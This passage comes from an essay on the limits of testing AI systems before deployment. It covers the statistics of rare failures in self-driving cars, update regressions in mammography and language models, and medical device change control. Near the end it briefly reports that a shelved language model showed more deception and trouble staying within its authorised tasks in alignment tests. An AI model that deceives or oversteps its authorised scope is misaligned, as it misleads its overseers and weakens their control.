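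Other detectors look for low confidence, but a network can be confident and wrong. If a dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. The network may also have low confidence in an ordinary picture that is blurred, which causes the detector to raise a false alarm. SMIRK's filter raised a serious false alarm when it rejected images of a construction worker.

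Better algorithms may not be enough to distinguish new images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues gave one detector an unfair advantage by training it on features from both the familiar and the new images. It still could not fully separate them in the harder datasets, because the network's features did not capture the differences. They also found that larger networks, more data and combinations of several models did not fix the underlying problem.

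Dietterich is more hopeful about very large models trained on as much varied data as possible. A one-wheeled electric skateboard might never have appeared in such a model's training data, but the model could have learned enough about wheels, boards and riders to represent it as different from a bicycle. He reports major improvements in detection from this approach, but accepts that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. The two positions are compatible, since a detector can miss fewer novelties while its users still cannot know which ones it will miss.

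That last problem also affects tests of the detector. Engineers can withhold some kinds of object from training and count how many of them the detector flags, but the result predicts its performance in use only if the withheld objects are representative of future surprises. The National Academies committee concluded that nobody can check this before deployment. Collecting more unfamiliar objects doesn't solve this, because engineers will usually want to train the system to recognise any new object they have examples of.

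The committee therefore wants developers to keep looking for novelties after release, collect data on each one, and retrain and recheck the system. This brings the tests closer to field conditions over time, but developers add a new kind of object to the tests only after a system has already encountered it on the road or in a hospital ward.

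## Second premise: there is enough testing to find rare failures

Even a test that matches field conditions perfectly can miss a rare failure. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of testing needed to rule out a given failure rate, and for the rates that safety engineers want from critical systems, that amount is usually far more than anyone can carry out.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each test, and the result of one test has no effect on the others. The chance that a single test is clean, meaning that nothing fails, is 1 − p. The chance that n tests are all clean is therefore

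(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails in 1 percent of cases has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure, but only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300. After 300 clean tests, a tester can be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To get the general rule, set the chance to 5 percent and solve for n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After 3/p tests without a failure, testers have "95 percent confidence" that the failure rate is below p. This means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would fail at least once in 95 percent or more of such test series. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this system's failure rate is below p.

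Under the rule, a developer can support a moderate claim, such as a failure rate below one in 1,000, with about 3,000 clean tests. But Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish the much lower rates expected of software on which lives depend. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours would require 3 billion clean hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the system running day and night.

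Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for individual components, but even that would require about 64 million miles without a death.

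Less serious events are common enough to test for. In the same year, there were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Driving about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show a rate that low.

#### After a failure

These distances assume that nothing goes wrong. If one death occurs, the tester has to ask how likely a car with failure rate p would be to have no more than one death in n miles. For small p this chance is about

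e^(−np) × (1 + np)

which falls to 5 percent when np is 4.7.

| Deaths during the test | Tests or miles needed | Miles needed to match the US death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / p | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / p | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / p | 578 million |

A developer who plans to drive 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after one death gets two chances to pass. Under this policy, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Testers therefore need to set the stopping rule before they start.

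The developer would also want to repair whatever caused the death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the repair could make the earlier data obsolete, which would reset the count to zero.

Measuring a rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer because they would cause fewer deaths per mile.

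A larger fleet of three thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in five months, but a company with that many cars on public roads has more or less fielded them already. It can learn its death rate this way, as well as its crash rate, but too late to use either in deciding whether to release the cars in the first place.

### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini estimated that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing.

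To derive this, let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Before the test, treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t clean hours, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) makes each value plausible in proportion to e^(−λt). Scaling these weights so that they add up to 1 gives a probability density of t e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is then the average of e^(−λs) over this density:

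∫₀^∞ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the result is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000. If airlines expected to fly a type of aircraft for 100 million hours and wanted a 99 percent chance that its control software would never fail, they would first need 9.9 billion hours without failure.

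The exact figure depends on which prior represents "knowing nothing else." The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of surviving another t hours from 50 to 71 percent. Both figures are much too low for an aircraft. A clean record is good evidence only about periods shorter than the record.

### Adding confidence from before the test

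Assessors usually have evidence besides test results, such as design inspections, simulations or the performance of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test has no failures, an invented detail in the prior can determine the result.

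Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor supplies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem of this kind for self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the probability of a death per mile is no more than ε, the developer's engineering goal. The regulator requires a less demanding limit, p. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the regulator's limit is at least

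θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula represents the most sceptical position the assessor could hold. It assigns all the doubt, 1 − θ, to a car only just worse than the limit, because that is the unacceptable car most likely to produce a clean record.

In their example, the limit p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal ε is a hundred times lower. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal. After 69 million clean miles, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.99 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.47, so the assessor's confidence is at least

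(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who began with 10 percent confidence would need 476 million miles.

The saving in test miles is real, but most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test. The assessor started out 90 percent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, and after 69 million miles was 95 percent sure only that it was as safe as one. An assessor who started out 95 percent sure would need no testing to reach the same conclusion. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the initial 90 percent is justified.

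Zhao and colleagues suggested that this confidence could come from a safety subsystem that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and contains no learned model. Engineers could verify this subsystem by conventional methods and check what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to have no safety faults. This is reasonable, but the confidence then comes mainly from the part of the car that is not learned.

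After one death, the same theorem raises the distance the assessor needs from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can be safer than one death per million billion miles. The sceptic can argue that a good car might be close to that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, and so treat the death as strong evidence that the car is bad. The exact limit is hard to justify, but a minimum death rate a thousand times higher would still require more than 900 million miles of driving.

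Assessors can also use the method to apply evidence from one place to another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to expand to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. With 99 percent confidence, it needs another 19 million clean miles there, and with 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million. A small doubt about whether the test resembles the field can therefore add a lot of testing.

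#### When tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that each mile is an independent test. In practice, conditions persist from one mile to the next, so a million miles driven through a dry summer don't test how a car handles ice.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They found that additional clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. At first a clean record suggests that the system is reliable, but as the record grows, it becomes more plausible that failures occur in clusters and the test has stayed in one long benign stretch. In some cases, a few scattered failures would give more confidence than a perfect record, because they would count against this explanation. Salako and Zhao advised assessors to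 establish enough confidence by other means before testing, since otherwise even a favourable test will be futile.

### Making dangerous situations more common

Most miles of driving provide little information because nothing dangerous happens. Accelerated testing creates dangerous situations on purpose and then weights the results, as in Dietterich's runway example. If the testers run n simulated drives, the estimated probability of a crash per drive is

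(1/n) Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

The difficulty is choosing how to make traffic more dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice. The surrounding cars mostly behave like the ordinary drivers in recorded traffic data, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed more than 99 percent of the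 data.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives in the dangerous traffic, compared with 1.6 in every 10 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. The savings were very large:

| Test | Drives needed in ordinary traffic | Drives needed in accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
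| Simulated motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

Each figure is the number of drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. On the test tracks, a real car reacted to virtual traffic that a computer added to its surroundings, so nobody was in danger.

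Speed-ups like these might reduce 275 million miles of testing to a few thousand. But the estimate is correct only for crashes that the test can produce, so q(x) must be above zero for every drive that could end in a crash. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but left out weather, roadworks and other conditions that they suggested adding later, so a car that crashes only in heavy rain would record no crashes in their test.

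A subtler error occurs when the test can produce a certain kind of crash but rarely does. Each such crash would have a large weight, and a short test will probably include none, so the estimate will usually be too low. One of the training methods that Feng and colleagues tried underestimated the crash rate. They could tell because they had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. A developer who needs accelerated testing because ordinary testing is impossible will have no such figure for comparison.

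### Scenario tests and the remaining risk

Carmakers mostly rely on scenario tests of difficult situations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice lacks the statistics needed to support a safety claim. Testers have no principled rule for when to stop. They often measure coverage, the share of listed scenarios they have tried, but even full coverage does not show how often the car will crash.

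In principle, the remedy is the weighted sum used for the mammogram program, with scenario types in place of tumour sizes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes such an approach, based on how many times per hour of driving a car is expected to meet each scenario. It concludes that researchers still need to work out which scenario types a complete assessment must include.

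Zhao and colleagues also questioned whether scenario testing always improves a car's safety more than random driving does. Their comparison assumed that engineers repair any fault they find. An invented example shows how either method can do better. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and engineers can run 10,000 tests. Scenario testing gives each type 100 tests, while random driving encounters each type as often as it occurs in real traffic. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1 percent of the scenarios of one type.

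| How common the faulty type is on the road | Chance that random driving finds the fault | Chance that scenario testing finds it | Failure rate if nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 scenarios | 1% | 63% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 2 scenarios | Almost 100% | 63% | 1 in 200 |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the rare fault, but random driving is better at finding the common one, which is 5,000 times more harmful. A team that judged its tests by the number of faults found could easily prefer the wrong method. Zhao and colleagues cited an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing hundreds of these faults would make little difference to users.

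The comparison is simplified, since real cars have many faults and repairs can introduce new ones. It also assumes that testers divide their effort equally, which a sensible team would not do if it knew which scenarios were common. Still, it gives reason to doubt that harder tests automatically produce a safer system.

#### Checking the simulator

Most scenario tests take place in simulation, so the statistics also have to account for the simulator's errors. Zhao and colleagues proposed comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. These results give only 83 percent confidence, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, the simulated rate rises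 to 2.9 percent and the simulator passes.

The testers then run 50,000 scenarios in the simulator and obtain a rate between 2.69 and 2.98 percent. That precision applies only to the simulator. The road estimate, 3.4 percent, is outside the range, and the check allowed the two rates to differ by 2 percentage points. The method is even weaker for rare failures. If the true rate of fatal crashes is one in 10 million scenarios, 500 road tests will almost certainly include none, and a simulator that wrongly makes such crashes impossible would still match the road data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this problem and wanted to supplement the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how it was developed.

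### Backing up the learned model

Engineers seldom rely on one component to achieve an extreme failure rate. They add an independent safeguard, so that an accident requires two failures at once. Suppose a learned driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and a separate emergency brake fails to catch one mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the rate of dangerous mistakes that nothing catches is

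1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

The developer would need 30 million clean hours to support this figure by testing the whole car. Testing the two parts separately takes only about 30,000 clean hours for the driving system and 3,000 clean trials for the brake, so redundancy seems to reduce the testing a thousandfold.

The multiplication fails when the two parts have a common weakness. Thick fog might hide a pedestrian from both the driving system and the brake. The correct formula is

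P(both fail) = P(driving system fails) × P(brake fails, given that the driving system has failed)

Suppose a shared cause such as fog accounts for 1 percent of the driving system's mistakes, and the brake always fails in those cases. The second probability is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. The car has 1.1 uncaught mistakes per million hours, 11 times as many as the simple product gives.

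Separate tests of the parts would not reveal this. The testers would have to try the brake in about 3,000 situations where the driving system had really failed. At one mistake per 10,000 hours, collecting that many takes 30 million hours, which is the testing the safeguard was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several versions of a program written by separate teams. Experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates, so engineers have to assume that they do.

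Shared causes of failure are a particular concern with learned models, since two models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same underlying model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is invalid. Retraining can also change a safety subsystem's success rate, which, as Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019, depends on the situations that the learned part creates for it. A new version of the driving system might make fewer mistakes, but the brake might catch a smaller share of them.

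Safeguards are still worth having, because even with the shared cause, the emergency brake in the example prevents almost 99 percent of the accidents. Engineers can also make shared causes less likely by giving the backup a different kind of sensor and much simpler software. Their confidence that the two parts fail independently then comes mostly from analysing the design.

### When the records are incomplete

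All these inferences require an accurate count of failures. The simplest counting error is to miss some. If testers notice only half of the failures, they need twice as many tests with no observed failure, 6/p instead of 3/p, to support the same claim.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined the problem of a log that records every failure but not its type. They considered a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous plan. They used conservative Bayesian inference to compare an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only the total number.

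As long as there were no failures, both assessors needed the same number of correct decisions to reach 95 percent confidence. After a single failure, their conclusions differed widely. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. The assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor who did not know it. When the evidence about the monitor was weaker to begin with, the better-informed assessor could never regain that confidence.

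Less information makes the monitor look better for a reason similar to that for the single death. An assessor who knows that the monitor allowed something dangerous has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make this mistake, even if it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. If so, the failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred cannot draw this conclusion. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows, and use the lowest confidence.

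The factor of 1,000 comes from an illustrative calculation with extreme targets and the most sceptical assumptions available, so it does not show the typical effect of poor records. Salako and Muhammad also did not model failures that testers mislabel or miss. Mislabelling is hard to avoid with a monitor like this one, because if it makes the car brake and nothing happens, testers have to work out what would have happened otherwise before they can decide whether the braking was a failure. But the study does expose a flaw in the common argument that a cautious enough method will compensate for limited data, because the method's guarantee covers only the evidence that the assessor enters.

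### What a realistic amount of testing can establish

Testing measures moderate failure rates well, and many learned models still have moderate failure rates. The 2,552 sepsis cases in the Michigan study were enough to estimate the Epic model's miss rate, 67 percent, to within about 2 percentage points. A hospital could have discovered from a hundred sepsis cases that the model missed most of them. For systems like this, a shortage of tests seldom excuses an unexpected failure rate.

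Testing alone cannot support a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours. A developer who claims this is relying on other evidence, such as a simple safeguard that engineers have verified, an analysis of shared causes, or long experience with similar designs. The claim can be no stronger than that evidence. Little such evidence exists for a learned model without a safeguard, because engineers cannot inspect how it produces its outputs as they would inspect a conventional design.

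Between these extremes, whether there is enough testing depends on how the number of tests compares with the amount of use. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations with a chatbot has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100,000 tests. If the public then has a billion conversations with the chatbot, the failure will occur about 1,000 times.

Testing is also better at measuring how often a system fails than at finding all the ways it can fail. For example, a system with 1,000 separate faults, each causing one failure per million uses, would fail about once in every 1,000 uses. In 100,000 tests, the developer would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20 percent. But those failures would expose only about 95 of the faults, and repairing all 95 would lower the failure rate by less than a tenth. The other 905 or so would remain in the fielded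 system, and each could cause a kind of failure the developer had not seen in testing.

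## Third and fourth premises: changes after testing, and who acts on the results

A test result describes one version of a system in one setting at one time. The third premise is that people keep using that version in that setting. Even if this is true at first, it becomes less true as developers update the model, hospitals replace their scanners and users change their habits.

### Updates that fix some cases and break others

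Repairing hand-written software usually changes a few lines, and a reviewer can often work out what depends on them. Retraining a learned model can change all of its parameters at once. The new version may be better on average but still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips, and the cases that the update corrects positive flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a slight shift in the boundary between two categories can reverse a confident, correct prediction.

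An overall score hides most of this, because

change in correct answers = positive flips − negative flips

An update that corrects 60 cases and breaks 50 raises the score as much as one that corrects 10 and breaks none, but the first will surprise users far more often.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, measured the flips in Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. They ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at those screenings without the program's help. Another 200, called interval cancers, were diagnosed in the two years after a screening that had not found them.

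| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 737 | 200 |
| Top score from the old version | 642 | 90 |
| Gained the top score with the update | 58 | 23 |
| Lost the top score with the update | 11 | 24 |
| Top score from the new version | 689 | 89 |

The update raised the usual measure, AUROC, from 0.908 to 0.928 for all the cancers. However, the entire net gain in top scores came from cancers that radiologists had found on their own. Among the interval cancers, where a second opinion would have been most valuable, the new version did no better than the old one. Twenty-four interval cancers lost their top score, and both radiologists had judged 20 of them to be normal. Some of these cancers may have been invisible at the time, which would make a low score reasonable. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 healthy women whom radiologists had recalled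 for further tests, up from 774. The study covers one program and one make of mammography machine, so the balance of gains and losses could differ elsewhere.

Language models behave similarly. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of several small models with public parameters in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In the five pairs they focused on, the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. Yet on one set of programming problems, each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. In an arithmetic problem about a teacher who gives five classes each weekday, an older model calculated the income correctly, but its successor apparently counted five classes for the whole working week.

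If developers could predict which cases would flip, they could send those cases to the older model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including low confidence and large differences between the two models' predictions. None worked best for every task and every update. They also sent the riskiest 10 percent of cases to the older model, which repaired some negative flips but lost some of the newer model's improvements. Only one of the three trials they described in detail produced a clear net gain. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the rates may differ for the largest current models.

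### Drift in equipment and in use

A model can also become less accurate without any update, because diseases, patient populations and equipment change, and the data it receives changes with them. Engineers call this drift. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* describes three fixed models that diagnosed breast tumours from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. When the researchers switched to data from a new version of the ultrasound machine's software, two of the models improved, one from an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.934, but the third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A hospital installing the new software might have regarded it as routine maintenance of a different product.

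Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found that image processing and radiation dose varied between machines and that software versions changed over time. It did not measure the effect on AI programs. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google tested its mammography system on 115,973 older mammograms, then tried it at 12 screening sites and found that the data had shifted enough that the threshold had to be reset. The trial did not affect patients' care, so the shift harmed nobody.

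Users can also change after testing. A good record can lead people to check a system's output less, or not at all, which makes that record out of date. Suppose the mammogram program from earlier sections misses 5 of every 100 tumours, and during the trial radiologists catch 4 of those 5. After several years of mostly good advice, they check less carefully and catch only 2. The number of tumours that nobody finds has risen from 1 to 3, though the program and the patients are the same as before. If managers then decide that the program is reliable enough to work alone, the number rises to 5.

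Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, described this as a general tendency of systems to "migrate toward the edges of safety" under pressures such as budget cuts and staff reductions.

### How often changes lead to recalls

Recall records give some idea of how much harm comes from changes and how much from faults present at release. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 US recalls involving AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1997 and March 2024.

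| Recorded cause | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Changes to software | 7 | 4% |
| Other changes (manufacturing process, labelling, supplier) | 4 | 2% |
| Still under investigation | 37 | 23% |
| Everything else | 33 | 20% |

Changes of all kinds caused 11 of the 162 recalls, or 7 percent, compared with 5 percent for medical devices in general. Chen and colleagues considered this relatively high and urged manufacturers to verify every change. The difference is only weak evidence of a higher rate, because we would expect 8 such recalls at the general rate, and 11 or more would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

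Design faults caused 81 recalls, about seven times as many as changes did. If the categories are accurate, most of these faults already existed when the devices went on sale, so better testing beforehand might have found them. This modestly supports the case for testing.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Manufacturers largely decide which cause to record for a recall, and one that introduced a design fault in an update might record it as either a design fault or a change. The 37 unresolved recalls could more than quadruple the number due to changes. Many AI devices rarely change after clearance, which limits how many recalls changes could cause. A product that its maker updates every month could have a very different record. Gradual drift is hard to see, so it may never lead to a recall.

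### Retesting and change control plans

Developers can test again after every change. This takes less work than the first round of testing, because they can run both versions on the same cases and examine only those where the outputs differ. But retesting can still miss rare negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Even if a developer finds none in 300 cases, a product used a million times a year could still have almost 10,000 of them a year.

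Regulators have traditionally required a formal review of significant changes, which can discourage useful ones. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of reassessment in the European Union often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Keeping the model fixed protects patients from negative flips but leaves it exposed to drift.

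The US regulator's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews both together. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, the plan should include:

- a description of each intended modification
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing it
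- an assessment of its likely effects

The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new application.

One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from a chest scan. Its developers added a second neural network that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The old version found 34 of the 83 cases of the disease and correctly ruled it out in 188 of the other 217 patients. The new version found 37 and correctly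 ruled it out in 191. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, which implies that the update corrected 8 diagnoses and made 2 correct ones wrong.

The plan set the criteria for success in advance, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result. But the criteria were lenient. The developers had to show only that the new version's detection rate was no more than 10 percentage points below the old one's, a margin equal to about a quarter of the cases the old version found. They also reused the 300 patients from the original study, which allows a clean comparison between versions but can't show whether either version still works on today's patients and scanners. If the company tests many future versions on the same 300 patients, it will also gradually fit the product to them.

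Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. But the idea is spreading outside the US. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, although the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would add similar plans. In August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

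A plan can cover only changes its author foresees. It suits a company that intends to add patient age to a model, but is much less useful to one whose underlying technology will be replaced within a year. It also does not cover changes that others make, such as an update to the scanner. The rules for products built on generative AI are even less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

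### Monitoring and continual redesign

Monitoring in use can detect changes that nobody planned, but it may take a long time. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with tumours a year and the program's miss rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent. If the clinic raises an alarm at 10 or more misses a year, it will raise a false one about once in 35 years, but it will have only a 55 percent chance of noticing the doubling in any one year. The clinic will also learn of many misses only when patients develop symptoms.

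Staff can get faster warnings by monitoring the inputs or the scores, because they do not have to wait for a diagnosis. A new scanner that makes every image darker would show up within days, but subtler changes might not. Between the two versions of Transpara, the share of examinations with the top score rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, yet 116 of the 937 cancers either gained or lost that score. Someone monitoring only that share could easily have concluded that little had changed.

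Another source of early warning is the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they reveal a new kind of failure sooner. A car can record some of them automatically, such as sudden braking, but others are harder to detect. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car's log shows that it kept its distance. To recognise this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put. Dietterich thinks researchers still need to develop methods for this.

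Monitoring helps only if somebody can fix the problems it finds. Dietterich therefore argues that safety is a matter of continual control, an idea he takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The people who build, operate and regulate a system keep it safe by noticing disturbances and correcting for them, much as a thermostat responds when a room gets colder. The design is never finished, because engineers optimise a system against the hazards they know about, which can leave it fragile against others. The developer should therefore keep the original design process "on standby", with its data, tools and staff ready to resume work when a new hazard appears. In a longer version of the talk, Dietterich suggests that AI could diagnose which component contributed to a problem and might make small repairs itself, such as marking a new hazard for a car's route planner, while people handled larger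 redesigns.

This is a persuasive account of what to do about unknown hazards, which testing beforehand cannot rule out, but it has two difficulties. First, every redesign is also an update, so a team that redesigns more often creates more opportunities for negative flips and must retest each time. Second, the control depends on organisations whose budgets are subject to the cuts that Dietterich lists as disturbances, and if a company goes bankrupt, nobody is left on standby. Dietterich considers the problem especially serious for general-purpose AI, which has no defined operating domain, changes very often, and has poorly developed institutions for managing it after release.

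### When results decide a release, and when they may not

The fourth premise is that someone acts on the results. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release the language model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had been due in October and had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

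OpenAI later described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The test results clearly changed what the public received. The number of failures this prevented is unknowable because nobody outside the company used the shelved model. The case also depends on OpenAI's willingness to enforce a standard it sets for itself, even when doing so delays a product. A company under more financial pressure might lower the standard instead.

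Independent testers are one safeguard against this. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on weapons to the defence secretary and Congress, separately from the officials who buy them. In 2025 the secretary ordered a restructuring that cut the office's resources by 80 percent, according to *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025).

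Schmidt and Guertin, the office's two previous directors, expect the cuts to let serious flaws go unnoticed until combat. They say independent tests have repeatedly exposed critical problems that demonstrations and contractors' reports had missed. They also argue that less testing can slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they do not know. Both have an attachment to the office, and they give no figures on failures before and after the cuts. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because an office with fewer testers will record fewer faults even if weapons get worse.

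A decision to release also depends on the standard behind it. SMIRK met its requirement on repeated misses only because its team reported the results against a looser limit than the one it had written. This is less likely when the standard is set before the test and someone other than the developer enforces it. There are also options between full release and rejection. Google's trial led to a new threshold, and other results might lead a hospital to keep a second reader or restrict a program to certain scanners.

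### The cost of waiting

If a new system is already safer than what it would replace, delaying it for testing harms people. Larsen and colleagues mention a Swedish randomised trial in which radiologists using version 1.7 of Transpara found 29 percent more cancers at screening than radiologists working in the standard way. A clinic that had waited for version 2.1 would have gone without that benefit for years.

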